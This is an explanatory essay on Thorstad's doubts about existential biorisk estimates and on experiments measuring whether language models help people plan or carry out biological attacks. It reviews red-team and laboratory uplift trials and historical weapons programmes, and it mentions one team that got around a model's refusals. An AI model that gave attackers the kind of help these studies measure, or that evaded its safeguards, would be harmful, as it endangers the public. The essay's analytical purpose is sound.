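# David Thorstad's skepticism about bioweapons uplift from language models

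## What Thorstad argues and which claims he disputes

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a prominent critic of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. He criticises, among other views, high estimates of biorisk, the risk of serious harm from biological agents, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Several leading effective altruists estimate at least a 1 percent chance that a biological disaster will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects before 2100. Thorstad has looked for an argument that justifies such numbers and says he has not found one. His doubts also bear on a newer claim, that language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) will help people carry out biological attacks they could not otherwise manage.

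Thorstad came to the subject through a three-year postdoctoral post at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which had ties to effective altruism. He started in 2020, and his contract committed half of his time to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. In Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad* (2025), an episode of a bioethics podcast, he praised effective altruism's work on poverty and global health and called himself a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their outcomes. He objected to the movement's later turn toward existential risk because he thought the evidence for it was much thinner. In October 2025 he told the podcast Into AI Safety that he was collecting his objections in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*.

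Thorstad makes his case about biorisk on a blog he launched in December 2022 as Ineffective Altruism and had renamed Reflective Altruism by May 2023. His series "Exaggerating the risks" covers climate change, then AI systems that seek power, and then biorisk, starting in Part 9. In Part 13, dated 29 December 2023, he examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. Thorstad later reported that he had finished the biorisk posts.

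### The claims in dispute

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, who helped found effective altruism, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so a plague that killed half the world would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. His figure for engineered pandemics, about 3.3 percent, is more than three hundred times his figure for natural ones. It is also the top of the range that Thorstad found among leading effective altruists, whose estimates for all biological causes together ran from 1.0 to 3.3 percent.

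The warnings about language models came mostly in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT made them famous. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, wrote that models such as GPT-4 could already supply information that might have let past biological weapons efforts succeed. That July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that Google and textbooks do not provide. He said that current models could not reliably provide it either, but that models might do so within two or three years. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024) cites other statements from the period, ranging from a prediction that the tools would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" to a much milder statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, that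 the new capabilities were "likely to pose some biosecurity risks". The milder statement could be true even if Ord's estimate were a thousand times too high.

Any such warning about a language model depends on a comparison with a baseline, which is what a person could do without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. Uplift is how much more the same person can do with the model. For example, if 100 people who had never opened a washing machine each tried to replace its worn bearings, 30 might succeed with a search engine and repair videos, and 36 if they also had a chatbot. The baseline would then be 30 percent and the uplift 6 percentage points. An observer who only read the chatbot's answers and found them correct might credit it with all 36 repairs. If most people failed because freeing a seized bolt takes practice, even a perfect explanation would help very few more of them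 succeed.

### The argument, premise by premise

Thorstad does not number his steps, but the reasoning in Part 13 comes to this:

Premise 1: A claim that is implausible at the outset needs strong evidence before anyone should accept it.

The second premise is that a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 is such a claim, because there are independent grounds for doubting it.

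Premise 3: The arguments that Ord and others have offered do not overcome those grounds.

Conclusion: The high estimates are unsupported.

Thorstad starts from the premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which he takes from Carl Sagan and others. When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he just meant implausible. The premise therefore supports little by itself, and his case depends on his reasons for doubt.

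In Parts 9 to 11, Thorstad gives a dozen reasons to doubt high estimates of existential biorisk, and several reappear in his discussion of Ord. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Societies that lost a quarter to a half of their people to bubonic plague recovered, as Ord stresses. Modern public health adds protection. Measures such as distancing may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and vaccines followed. Thorstad also points to a thousand-page study of risky pathogen research that the US government commissioned in 2014. The largest death toll modelled in the study was 80 million, about 1 percent of the present world population, and the study did not mention existential risk. He adds that most experts are skeptical of estimates like Ord's,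 a claim that several of his readers dispute.

These grounds are much stronger against natural pandemics than against engineered ones. The diseases in the fossil record were all natural, and Ord uses the same record to argue that the natural risk is small. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023. He wrote that no study of the present could show this, because 2085 has not happened yet. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted Part 13 on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that trends still offer some evidence and that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. Byrnes's point is a sound objection to inferring future safety directly from today's weak capabilities, but it gives no reason to choose 1 in 30 in particular.

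Thorstad's post responds in most detail to Ord's positive arguments. Ord describes fast progress in biology (the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 after 2007) and a record of escapes from secure laboratories. He concludes that even the strictest containment is inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu or worse. Thorstad replies that this doesn't address the question, since no one thinks a repeat of 1918 would have a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity's prospects. Ord also suggests that deterrence could push state programmes toward a pathogen that threatens everyone. Thorstad answers that governments already have a deterrent they can aim better, nuclear weapons, and that Ord gives the deterrence argument a single sentence.

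Ord also suggests that deaths from biological attacks may follow a power law, in which rare, very large events account for much of the expected harm. If so, a history of small attacks would be weak evidence that future attacks will be small. Thorstad grants this possibility but reports that even the most favourable published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude below Ord's. He says the same of many estimates by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose work he reviews in Part 12.

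### From a larger pool of people to a language model

Ord's remaining argument is the one that leads to language models. Techniques that once needed a leading laboratory become cheap and simple, more people can use them, and the users may come to include somebody who wants to kill everyone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, Ord said that the pool could grow "thousands or millions of times larger". Neither he nor Thorstad writes the argument as a formula, but a product of four terms shows what it needs:

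expected catastrophes = N × m × s × c

Here N is the number of people with access to a technique, m the fraction of them who want to cause worldwide catastrophe, s the chance that such a person manages to carry out an attack, and c the chance that the attack grows into an existential catastrophe. In an invented example, if N rises from 10,000 to 10 million and m is one in ten million, the expected number of people with both access and the motive rises from 0.001 to 1. But if s is one in a thousand and c is one in ten thousand, the expected number of existential catastrophes is only one in ten million.

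In these terms, Thorstad objects that Ord argues for N and m but says next to nothing about s and c. Ord cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as proof that some groups want mass destruction. Thorstad disputes that reading of the cult, but his main reply is that Ord needed to show that advances in biotechnology will give such groups the means, not just that they have the motive. At this point in the chapter, Ord asks two rhetorical questions instead of arguing for this. In response, Thorstad cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expected any real attack to use a less than optimal pathogen and crude methods, and to cause far fewer deaths than the popular scenarios assume.

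Part 13 does not discuss language models, but a commenter had made the connection before it appeared. In November 2023, under the forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, the commenter directed people to Thorstad's earlier posts on biorisk. The connection is natural because a chatbot that explains laboratory work to anyone who asks is another way to enlarge the pool of people who can do it.

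The language-model version is stronger than the old argument in one respect, because it bears directly on s. Sandbrink said that models could both give more people access and supply information of a kind that might have turned past failures into successes. Amodei has since gone further and warned that people who already have expertise could cause destruction on a larger scale than before, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* That would raise c, or at least the number of deaths. Transformer itself concluded that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

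Applied to language models, Thorstad's objection to Ord raises two questions. The first is whether a model gives people anything that the baseline does not, and the second is whether earlier attackers failed because they lacked it. Both can be investigated now, unlike a forecast about 2085. Researchers can give one group of people a model, withhold it from another and compare the results, and historians can study why past programmes went wrong. So defenders of the 2023 warnings cannot claim that evidence is impossible to get, and skeptics have to keep up with the results as the models improve.

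### Whether "unsupported" means "low"

In a comment on the forum copy of Part 13, calebp accused Thorstad of repeating Ord's error by calling Ord's estimate extremely high without justifying that judgement or offering his own figure. calebp thought it would have been more reasonable to say that Ord's number was far above Thorstad's prior (the probability Thorstad gave the claim before weighing Ord's evidence) and that the evidence did not justify so large a change. JoshuaBlake replied that Thorstad had said this without the Bayesian vocabulary, and quoted the passage in which Thorstad asks for especially strong arguments because of the earlier reasons for doubt. After rereading the post, calebp agreed that it was more reasonable than it had seemed, but still would have liked a stated prior and a final number.

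JoshuaBlake was right about the structure of Thorstad's argument, which depends heavily on the starting probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach Ord's 1 in 30 risk of catastrophe, someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a factor of about 345, while someone who starts at 1 in 50 needs only 1.7. The same chapter of *The Precipice* could therefore fully persuade one reader and leave another at a small fraction of a percent. Thorstad's review of Ord's arguments shows that the risk is low only if Parts 9 to 11 have already established a low starting point. Without them, it shows that Ord has not made his case, but not how high the risk is.

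Thorstad believes that existential risk is low. According to Pierson and Gibert, he said on another podcast that if he had to give a number for all existential risks together, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. He keeps such figures out of his papers, and explained in comments on the forum that this is because he has not given adequate grounds for them. He also said that he calls an argument "inconclusive" so that readers can decide for themselves how badly it fares. This policy is scrupulous, but it leaves readers with only one indication of how far apart he and Ord are on engineered pandemics, the remark in Part 13 that the leading estimates are "a bit too high".

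When Pierson and Gibert asked whether the disagreement was really about starting points, Thorstad said that all of it was. He said that in conversations with effective altruists, both sides usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence, but then one side calls the claim crazy and the other calls it plausible. Pierson objected that someone in 1750 who predicted Moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded just as absurd, and that the rare true predictions are worth searching for. Thorstad replied that the search is worthwhile only if people can recognize the true predictions. He doubts that they can where there is almost no feedback, and he pointed to earlier alarms in the same circles about self-replicating nanomachines.

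He also argued there that when familiar dangers turn out to be small, the estimate of total risk should fall. Suppose someone gives each of ten possible causes of human extinction a 2 percent chance, for a total of roughly 20 percent, and investigation then rules out eight of them. If the total had independent support, the missing probability would have to move to the remaining two causes, giving each about 10 percent. Thorstad denies that it has such support, so the total should drop to about 4 percent. He thinks effective altruists have in effect held the total fixed and moved their worry to future biotechnology and AI, the causes about which least is known. The reasoning is sound, but it does not show that the original 2 percent for each remaining cause was right, and it does not help someone who has specific evidence about one of them.

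Thorstad said that when he presses effective altruists for a detailed account of how a pandemic could end humanity, they decline on the grounds that publishing one would be dangerous. People might say this whether or not they had a good argument, so an outsider can infer little from it. Thorstad responded by asking a senior figure why they did not take the argument to the CIA, but got no answer.

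How much evidence is enough also depends on the decision it is meant to support. Thorstad has charity budgets in mind. He told Into AI Safety that money moved to AI safety could have saved lives at about $5,000 each, and a speculative argument looks weak against that alternative. Anthropic faced a different choice when it put stricter safeguards on one of its models to stop it from giving dangerous help. The company called the step precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give uplift to people with a basic scientific education. A filter on a chatbot costs far less than a redirected aid programme, so weaker evidence may be enough to justify it.

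### Extinction and attacks that fall short of it

David Mathers, another forum commenter, drew the distinction that matters most for language models, between existential risk and a pandemic that kills a great many people. Commenting on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, he pointed out that Thorstad was writing mostly about existential risk. Advanced models might make bioterrorism easier and so contribute to such a pandemic, Mathers wrote, even if the risk to humanity as a whole stayed tiny. He suspected that Thorstad doubted this lesser danger too.

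*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports specialists' estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Such an epidemic would be among the worst deliberate or accidental disasters in history, but it would kill about one person in 80,000. This is far less severe than the existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics to which Ord assigns a 1 in 30 chance. Someone could expect several epidemics of the smaller kind this century and still think Ord's estimate absurd.

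Some of Thorstad's reasons for doubting that a biological attack could cause human extinction do not apply to smaller attacks. The fossil record, the recovery of societies struck by plague, and the size and spread of the human population suggest that some people would survive almost anything, but they are not reasons to doubt that an attack could kill 100,000. The American study that put the maximum at 80 million deaths is even evidence against such doubt, since its researchers took tens of millions of deaths seriously enough to model them. Thorstad's practical arguments still apply to smaller attacks. Well-funded programmes struggled to produce usable weapons, and Jefferson and colleagues expect that real attackers would do crude work.

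Thorstad does not treat the smaller harm as negligible. In Part 13, he agrees with most of what Ord says about weak governance, including that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has a tiny staff and that companies' checks on orders for synthetic DNA have gaps. He told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists had been right to warn about pandemics before COVID-19 and to say that the world had grown complacent again. When they discussed what frightens him about AI, he named armed drones that choose their own targets, deepfakes, fraud and digital theft, but not biological weapons.

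## Experiments comparing people with and without a language model

The earliest experiments on language models and biological attacks could not measure uplift because they had no comparable group attempting the same task with only a search engine. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice and colleagues asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how people obtain such viruses. Later that year, Gopal and colleagues gave people with college or graduate training in biology Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, and a copy they had retrained not to refuse. The participants posed as attackers looking for the 1918 influenza virus and found several of the steps they needed, but not all.

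The blogger 1a3orn criticized this gap in *Propaganda or Science*, after following up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about releasing powerful models openly. Most of the citations led either to the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues or to statements from Anthropic about data that outsiders could not see. 1a3orn proposed two tests for any warning of this kind. Under the substitution test, a model must provide information that people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the blocker test, the lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. A textbook on atomic physics fails the blocker test because would-be bomb makers mainly lack refined uranium.

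Both tests concern s, the chance that someone who wants to carry out an attack manages it. It can be split into two factors:

s = k × h

Here k is the chance that a person gets the necessary knowledge right, and h is the chance that they can do everything else once they have it. A model passes the substitution test if it raises k above the baseline. The blocker test depends on how low k was without the model. Since k cannot exceed 1, better knowledge alone can multiply s, the chance of success, by at most 1/k. If attackers already get the knowledge right nine times in ten, it can improve their chances by at most a ninth. If they get it right one time in a hundred, it could improve their chances a hundredfold, though those chances may still be tiny if h is small. A model that helped people with the practical work would also raise h.

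Replying to the criticism online, one of Gopal's co-authors agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one it did not show that current open models increased the risk from non-experts. But the co-author maintained that future models would, because a model is more like a cheap expert who answers questions as they come up than like a library. As a beginner in a laboratory, the co-author had mostly asked senior students which method to use, and had rarely needed to ask how to hold a pipette. 1a3orn answered that such questions are innocent in themselves, so any model that teaches biology would pose the same danger, whether or not people could download it. A commenter under *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* objected to the substitution test, arguing that small inconveniences put people off, so a model might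 add to the danger even where a patient search would turn up the same facts.

The argument about future models was reasonable in 2023, but the two experiments did not support it, because the participants' chat logs would have looked the same even if a search engine had worked just as well.

### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a red-team study with a control group. In a red-team study, people play attackers to test how dangerous a tool is. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes twelve teams of three people, who each planned an attack in one of four scenarios. The attackers in these scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, RAND randomly assigned one team the internet alone, as the control, one the internet and model A, and one the internet and model B.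 RAND did not name the models but said they dated from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. Most teams included someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), argued over their differences for two days, and then gave final scores. RAND combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a viability score, √(B × O). This formula penalises a plan that scores very low on either measure. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

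| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points worse than the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans came close to being good enough to carry out.

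Results from three extra teams, all with a model, suggested that the people mattered more than the model. Two of the teams had almost no experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the fifteen. The third was skilled at getting around a model's refusals and had the best score, 5.24. But its success came mainly from careful reading of published papers, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

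A null result like RAND's can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. If σ is the standard deviation of the teams' scores, the standard error of the difference between eight teams and four is σ × √(1/8 + 1/4), or about 0.61σ. With so few teams, a difference has to be about 2.2 standard errors, or about 1.4σ, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The scores in the table have a σ of about 0.89, so the difference would have to be about 1.2 points. A test that allows the two groups to have different spreads reproduces RAND's p-value and lowers the threshold to about 1.0, the figure that Mouton and colleagues give. If models improved plans by exactly that much, a study of this size would still miss the effect about half the time.

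The same scores give a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of using a model, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. On RAND's scale, plans become satisfactory at 7. The study is therefore good evidence that the models of 2023 did not raise the average plan from 3.5 to a satisfactory score, but it does not rule out an increase to 4.3.

Mouton and colleagues pointed out that they had tested only planning, that their volunteers might be poor stand-ins for real attackers, and that they had not tried models without safeguards. Model A refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google. The researchers wrote that "our results do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". ITIF nevertheless presented the study as part of a change of mind among experts, who it said had concluded that chatbots did not significantly help attackers. RAND itself later published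 the opposite view in Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025).

Thorstad did not use the RAND study in Part 13, which he posted the month before RAND published the results. Others brought the study into the debate. It is consistent with his complaint that Ord never shows how new technology would give attackers the means, but only for models that are now three years old.

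### Written plans since 2024

OpenAI published a larger comparison in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most. The biologists gained more than the students, contrary to the common view that chatbots mainly help amateurs.

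By 2025 the measured effects were larger. Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had its model Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. A ratio of scores can also mislead, since a plan that scores 50 out of 100 instead of 20 is two and a half times as good by this measure but may still fail. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan written with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Anthropic classed the danger as low probability and high impact.

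Anthropic has since tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, in a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with a model scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Again, nobody produced a plan the graders considered fully viable. This is the clearest sign so far that models now help trained people with written work in this area, and a skeptic can no longer cite the null results of 2024 as if they described current models.

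The evidence for non-experts is more mixed. Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned an attack with a search engine, another with a model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had written them. The model's instructions were sometimes as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the team confirmed a material improvement only in plans for radiological attacks, not biological ones.

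*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes another trial of this year's models. Twenty people had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One Kimi user scored 56, and the other nine scored about ten points combined. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. That does not follow, because no group worked with the internet alone. The trial shows only that most of these novices got little done in five hours and that one did far better.

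### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Both tested novices (people without professional laboratory training in the relevant biology) and used models from 2025.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 57 people worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47, who could program, mostly did a single task under one condition. According to the abstract, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a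 half times, so the novices still got most of the answers wrong. The questions were hard for everyone, however. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without them, while experts with the internet scored 22.2 percent. About nine in ten participants with models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards.

The models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people without them scored 58 percent and people with them scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and suspect this removed most of what a model could add. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from help finding the right source, which is the kind of help 1a3orn's substitution test would discount. Some models also refused to help with this task, and the researchers mistakenly left out part of the instructions,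 so the result is weak evidence either way.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with up to 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease.

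Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 40 percent of people with models and 19 percent of those without would finish. They calculated that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

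Other results from the trial slightly favour the models. In the model group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results most naturally suggest a modest benefit that the trial was too small to establish. Such a benefit is hard to reconcile with claims that chatbots in mid-2025 could make a novice into a competent virologist.

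Differences between the tasks could explain the gap between the two trials. A person answering a written question can sometimes complete the task by copying the model's answer. A plan has to fit many answers together, and graders mark it down if one part is wrong. In a laboratory, the person must also carry out each step and notice when the advice is bad, which is hard for someone who has never seen the procedure done correctly. Some of this takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and from colleagues. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, those with models also came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

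*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer and laboratory studies, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, had already asked researchers to examine every step from a person's intention to an actual release. A figure such as 4.16 describes only one of those steps, so it cannot be used in the formula for s as though it described the others too.

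### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the notebooks and chat transcripts of participants in the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. They concentrated on the task of choosing pieces of DNA from a list and joining them, the only one of the five tasks in which the model group did worse than the internet group. The trial had earlier looked like strong support for the view that a lack of practical skill holds novices back.

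In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so almost all the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work. But many of the 56 requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt.

For these 60 people, k was therefore about 29/60, or 48 percent, and h was about 12/29, or 41 percent. By the earlier formula, a perfect adviser could have raised their success rate from 20 percent to at most about 41 percent. The true gain would probably have been smaller, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, lack of knowledge was a real obstacle here, and a model can choose the pieces entirely on a computer.

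Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift, but in November 2026 they still described such a trial as yet to happen. Until someone runs it, the best laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year out of date and probably understates how much current models can help a novice.

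It also leaves out the people who might gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone attackers, who still struggle with the physical work, from organised groups, which can use better information because they already have skills and equipment. Suppose a model raises k from 0.5 to 1 for both. A novice with an h of 2 percent goes from a 1 percent chance of success to 2 percent, while a trained team with an h of 60 percent goes from 30 percent to 60 percent. Anthropic's trial with 33 biologists tested people closer to the second case, but it involved no lab work.

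## What past biological weapons efforts show

The record of people who tried to make biological weapons is short, but it is a useful check on experiments with volunteers, who have no wish to hurt anyone and stop when the study ends. Skeptics argue that groups with money, staff and years to work have failed to kill large numbers of people with biological agents. These groups could read the published science, so missing information was probably not their main obstacle, and a chatbot would not have helped them much.

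Much of this argument rests on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1980s and 1990s. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, described it as the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. He concluded from its failure that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. Peter Bergen, in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, writes that the cult had tens of thousands of followers and received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. It recruited scientists and worked on two biological agents, but failed to turn either into a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

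The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Bergen gives the death toll as 13 and Transformer as 14, and Fox News reported more than 6,000 injured. Ord counts 22 deaths across all of the cult's chemical attacks. The subway attack was clumsy, and a competent one could have killed hundreds.

### What the cult wanted

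Everyone in this debate accepts that Aum's biological work failed, including Ord, in a passage that Thorstad quotes. Rosenau and others conclude from the failure that such work is difficult. Thorstad instead disputes claims about the cult's aims. In his blog post *Epistemics* (2023), he objects to Ord's statement that Aum wanted to destroy humanity and to a similar one by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. He relies on a book about the cult by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. According to Lifton, Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, expected to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers and then rebuild Japan and eventually the world. A leading doctor in the cult said that it would restore medicine from the ground up.

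Thorstad gives two reasons why it matters whether a cult wants to kill everyone or to spare its own members. Effective altruists themselves hold that killing everyone is vastly worse than killing nearly everyone, because survivors can rebuild. Killing everyone outside the cult is also much harder than killing everyone, since a bunker, an island or a vaccine that saved the cult would probably save other people too.

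If Lifton is right, Ord has lost his best example of a group that wants human extinction. But the correction has little bearing on lesser disasters. In the earlier product N × m × s × c, Aum still counts toward m, the fraction of people who want a worldwide catastrophe. Its wish to survive mainly lowers c, the chance that an attack becomes an existential catastrophe. Thorstad writes in the post that the world is "replete with groups that want to kill most of humanity". This is a large concession for a skeptic, and it is in some tension with Part 13, where he cites Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks.

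### The Soviet programme

Thorstad uses the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history, to show how hard the weapons are to make. Ord describes more than a dozen secret laboratories, 9,000 scientists and stockpiles that reportedly included over 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad complains that Ord reports all the frightening facts but leaves out how far the programme fell short. He quotes a weapons expert who said that in 20 years the Soviets never produced a biological weapon that would change the outcome of a war, or even a battle, compared with the weapons they already had.

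That is a demanding standard for a country with nuclear missiles, and a weapon could fail it and still kill thousands of people. The expert also warned that outsiders do not fully know what the programme did. Ord mentions accidents at Soviet sites that caused lethal outbreaks of smallpox and anthrax, so the work was dangerous whether or not it gave the army anything useful. Thorstad's example still shows that thousands of trained people with state support found it slow and difficult to turn microbes into reliable weapons.

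### Why written instructions were not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American bioweapons programmes. In a December 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she said that the main barrier to developing bioweapons was knowledge rather than materials or equipment, and that much of this knowledge was tacit, meaning that written instructions do not fully convey it. For example, biologists say that cells look happy but struggle to explain what they mean.

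She thinks such skill matters more in biology than in chemistry or nuclear engineering because living organisms react to small differences in handling and surroundings. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent a year in a New York laboratory learning one routine preparation, but could not repeat it at home. The suspected cause was the water, but nobody was sure. Skill with one microbe also transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails and switches agents mostly has to start again.

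Her interviews suggest that this takes years. At Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American scientists, who had no one to learn from, told her they needed about two decades. In another Soviet case, one institute sent another a sample of an anthrax weapon and 400 pages of documentation. The second institute spent two years trying to reproduce it and failed. Its staff then brought in the weapon's designers but needed three more years to make a version, which still differed from the original.

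This last case is the closest in the history to an uplift experiment. The second institute had trained staff, and its documents were surely better than anything a chatbot would tell a stranger. But unlike the designers, the 400 pages of documents could not answer questions. A language model falls somewhere between the documents and the designers, since it can answer questions but cannot demonstrate the work at the bench.

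Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that secrecy makes bioweapons development harder because it restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme. A person who has solved a problem may never meet the colleague who needs the solution. Secret programmes also promote people for loyalty, and South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. When an interviewer worried that the next group might have better managers, she replied that secrecy creates the pressure to choose loyalty over competence, and that none of the groups that failed had enough relevant expertise to begin with.

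Her reply weakens the usual skeptical argument. She says that Aum's staff had no expertise suited to the agents they chose, and that the virologist who led them was working on bacteria. If so, Aum lacked necessary knowledge, some of which a model might have supplied, and its failure does not show that people with that knowledge fail anyway.

### Mistakes that advice might have prevented

Sandbrink makes this case from much the same history. Aum's researchers apparently misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents they were trying to make. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist, a microbiologist who specialised in food production, tried to learn the subject as he went. Iraq had the equipment for one stage of its work but could not carry out that stage, probably because its staff did not know how. Sandbrink reports that GPT-4 readily explained the point Aum had missed.

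Aum could also have found the explanation in a library, so this kind of help might fail 1a3orn's substitution test. But people do not look up a mistake they do not know they are making, while a model that reads their plan can point it out unasked. Aum supports Sandbrink's argument on this point. It is less clear how much further this help would have taken the cult, because he thinks its other main biological project most likely failed for lack of tacit knowledge. He suggests that tailored advice from a model might have helped there as well, but leaves open whether instructions in words can do enough for people with little laboratory experience.

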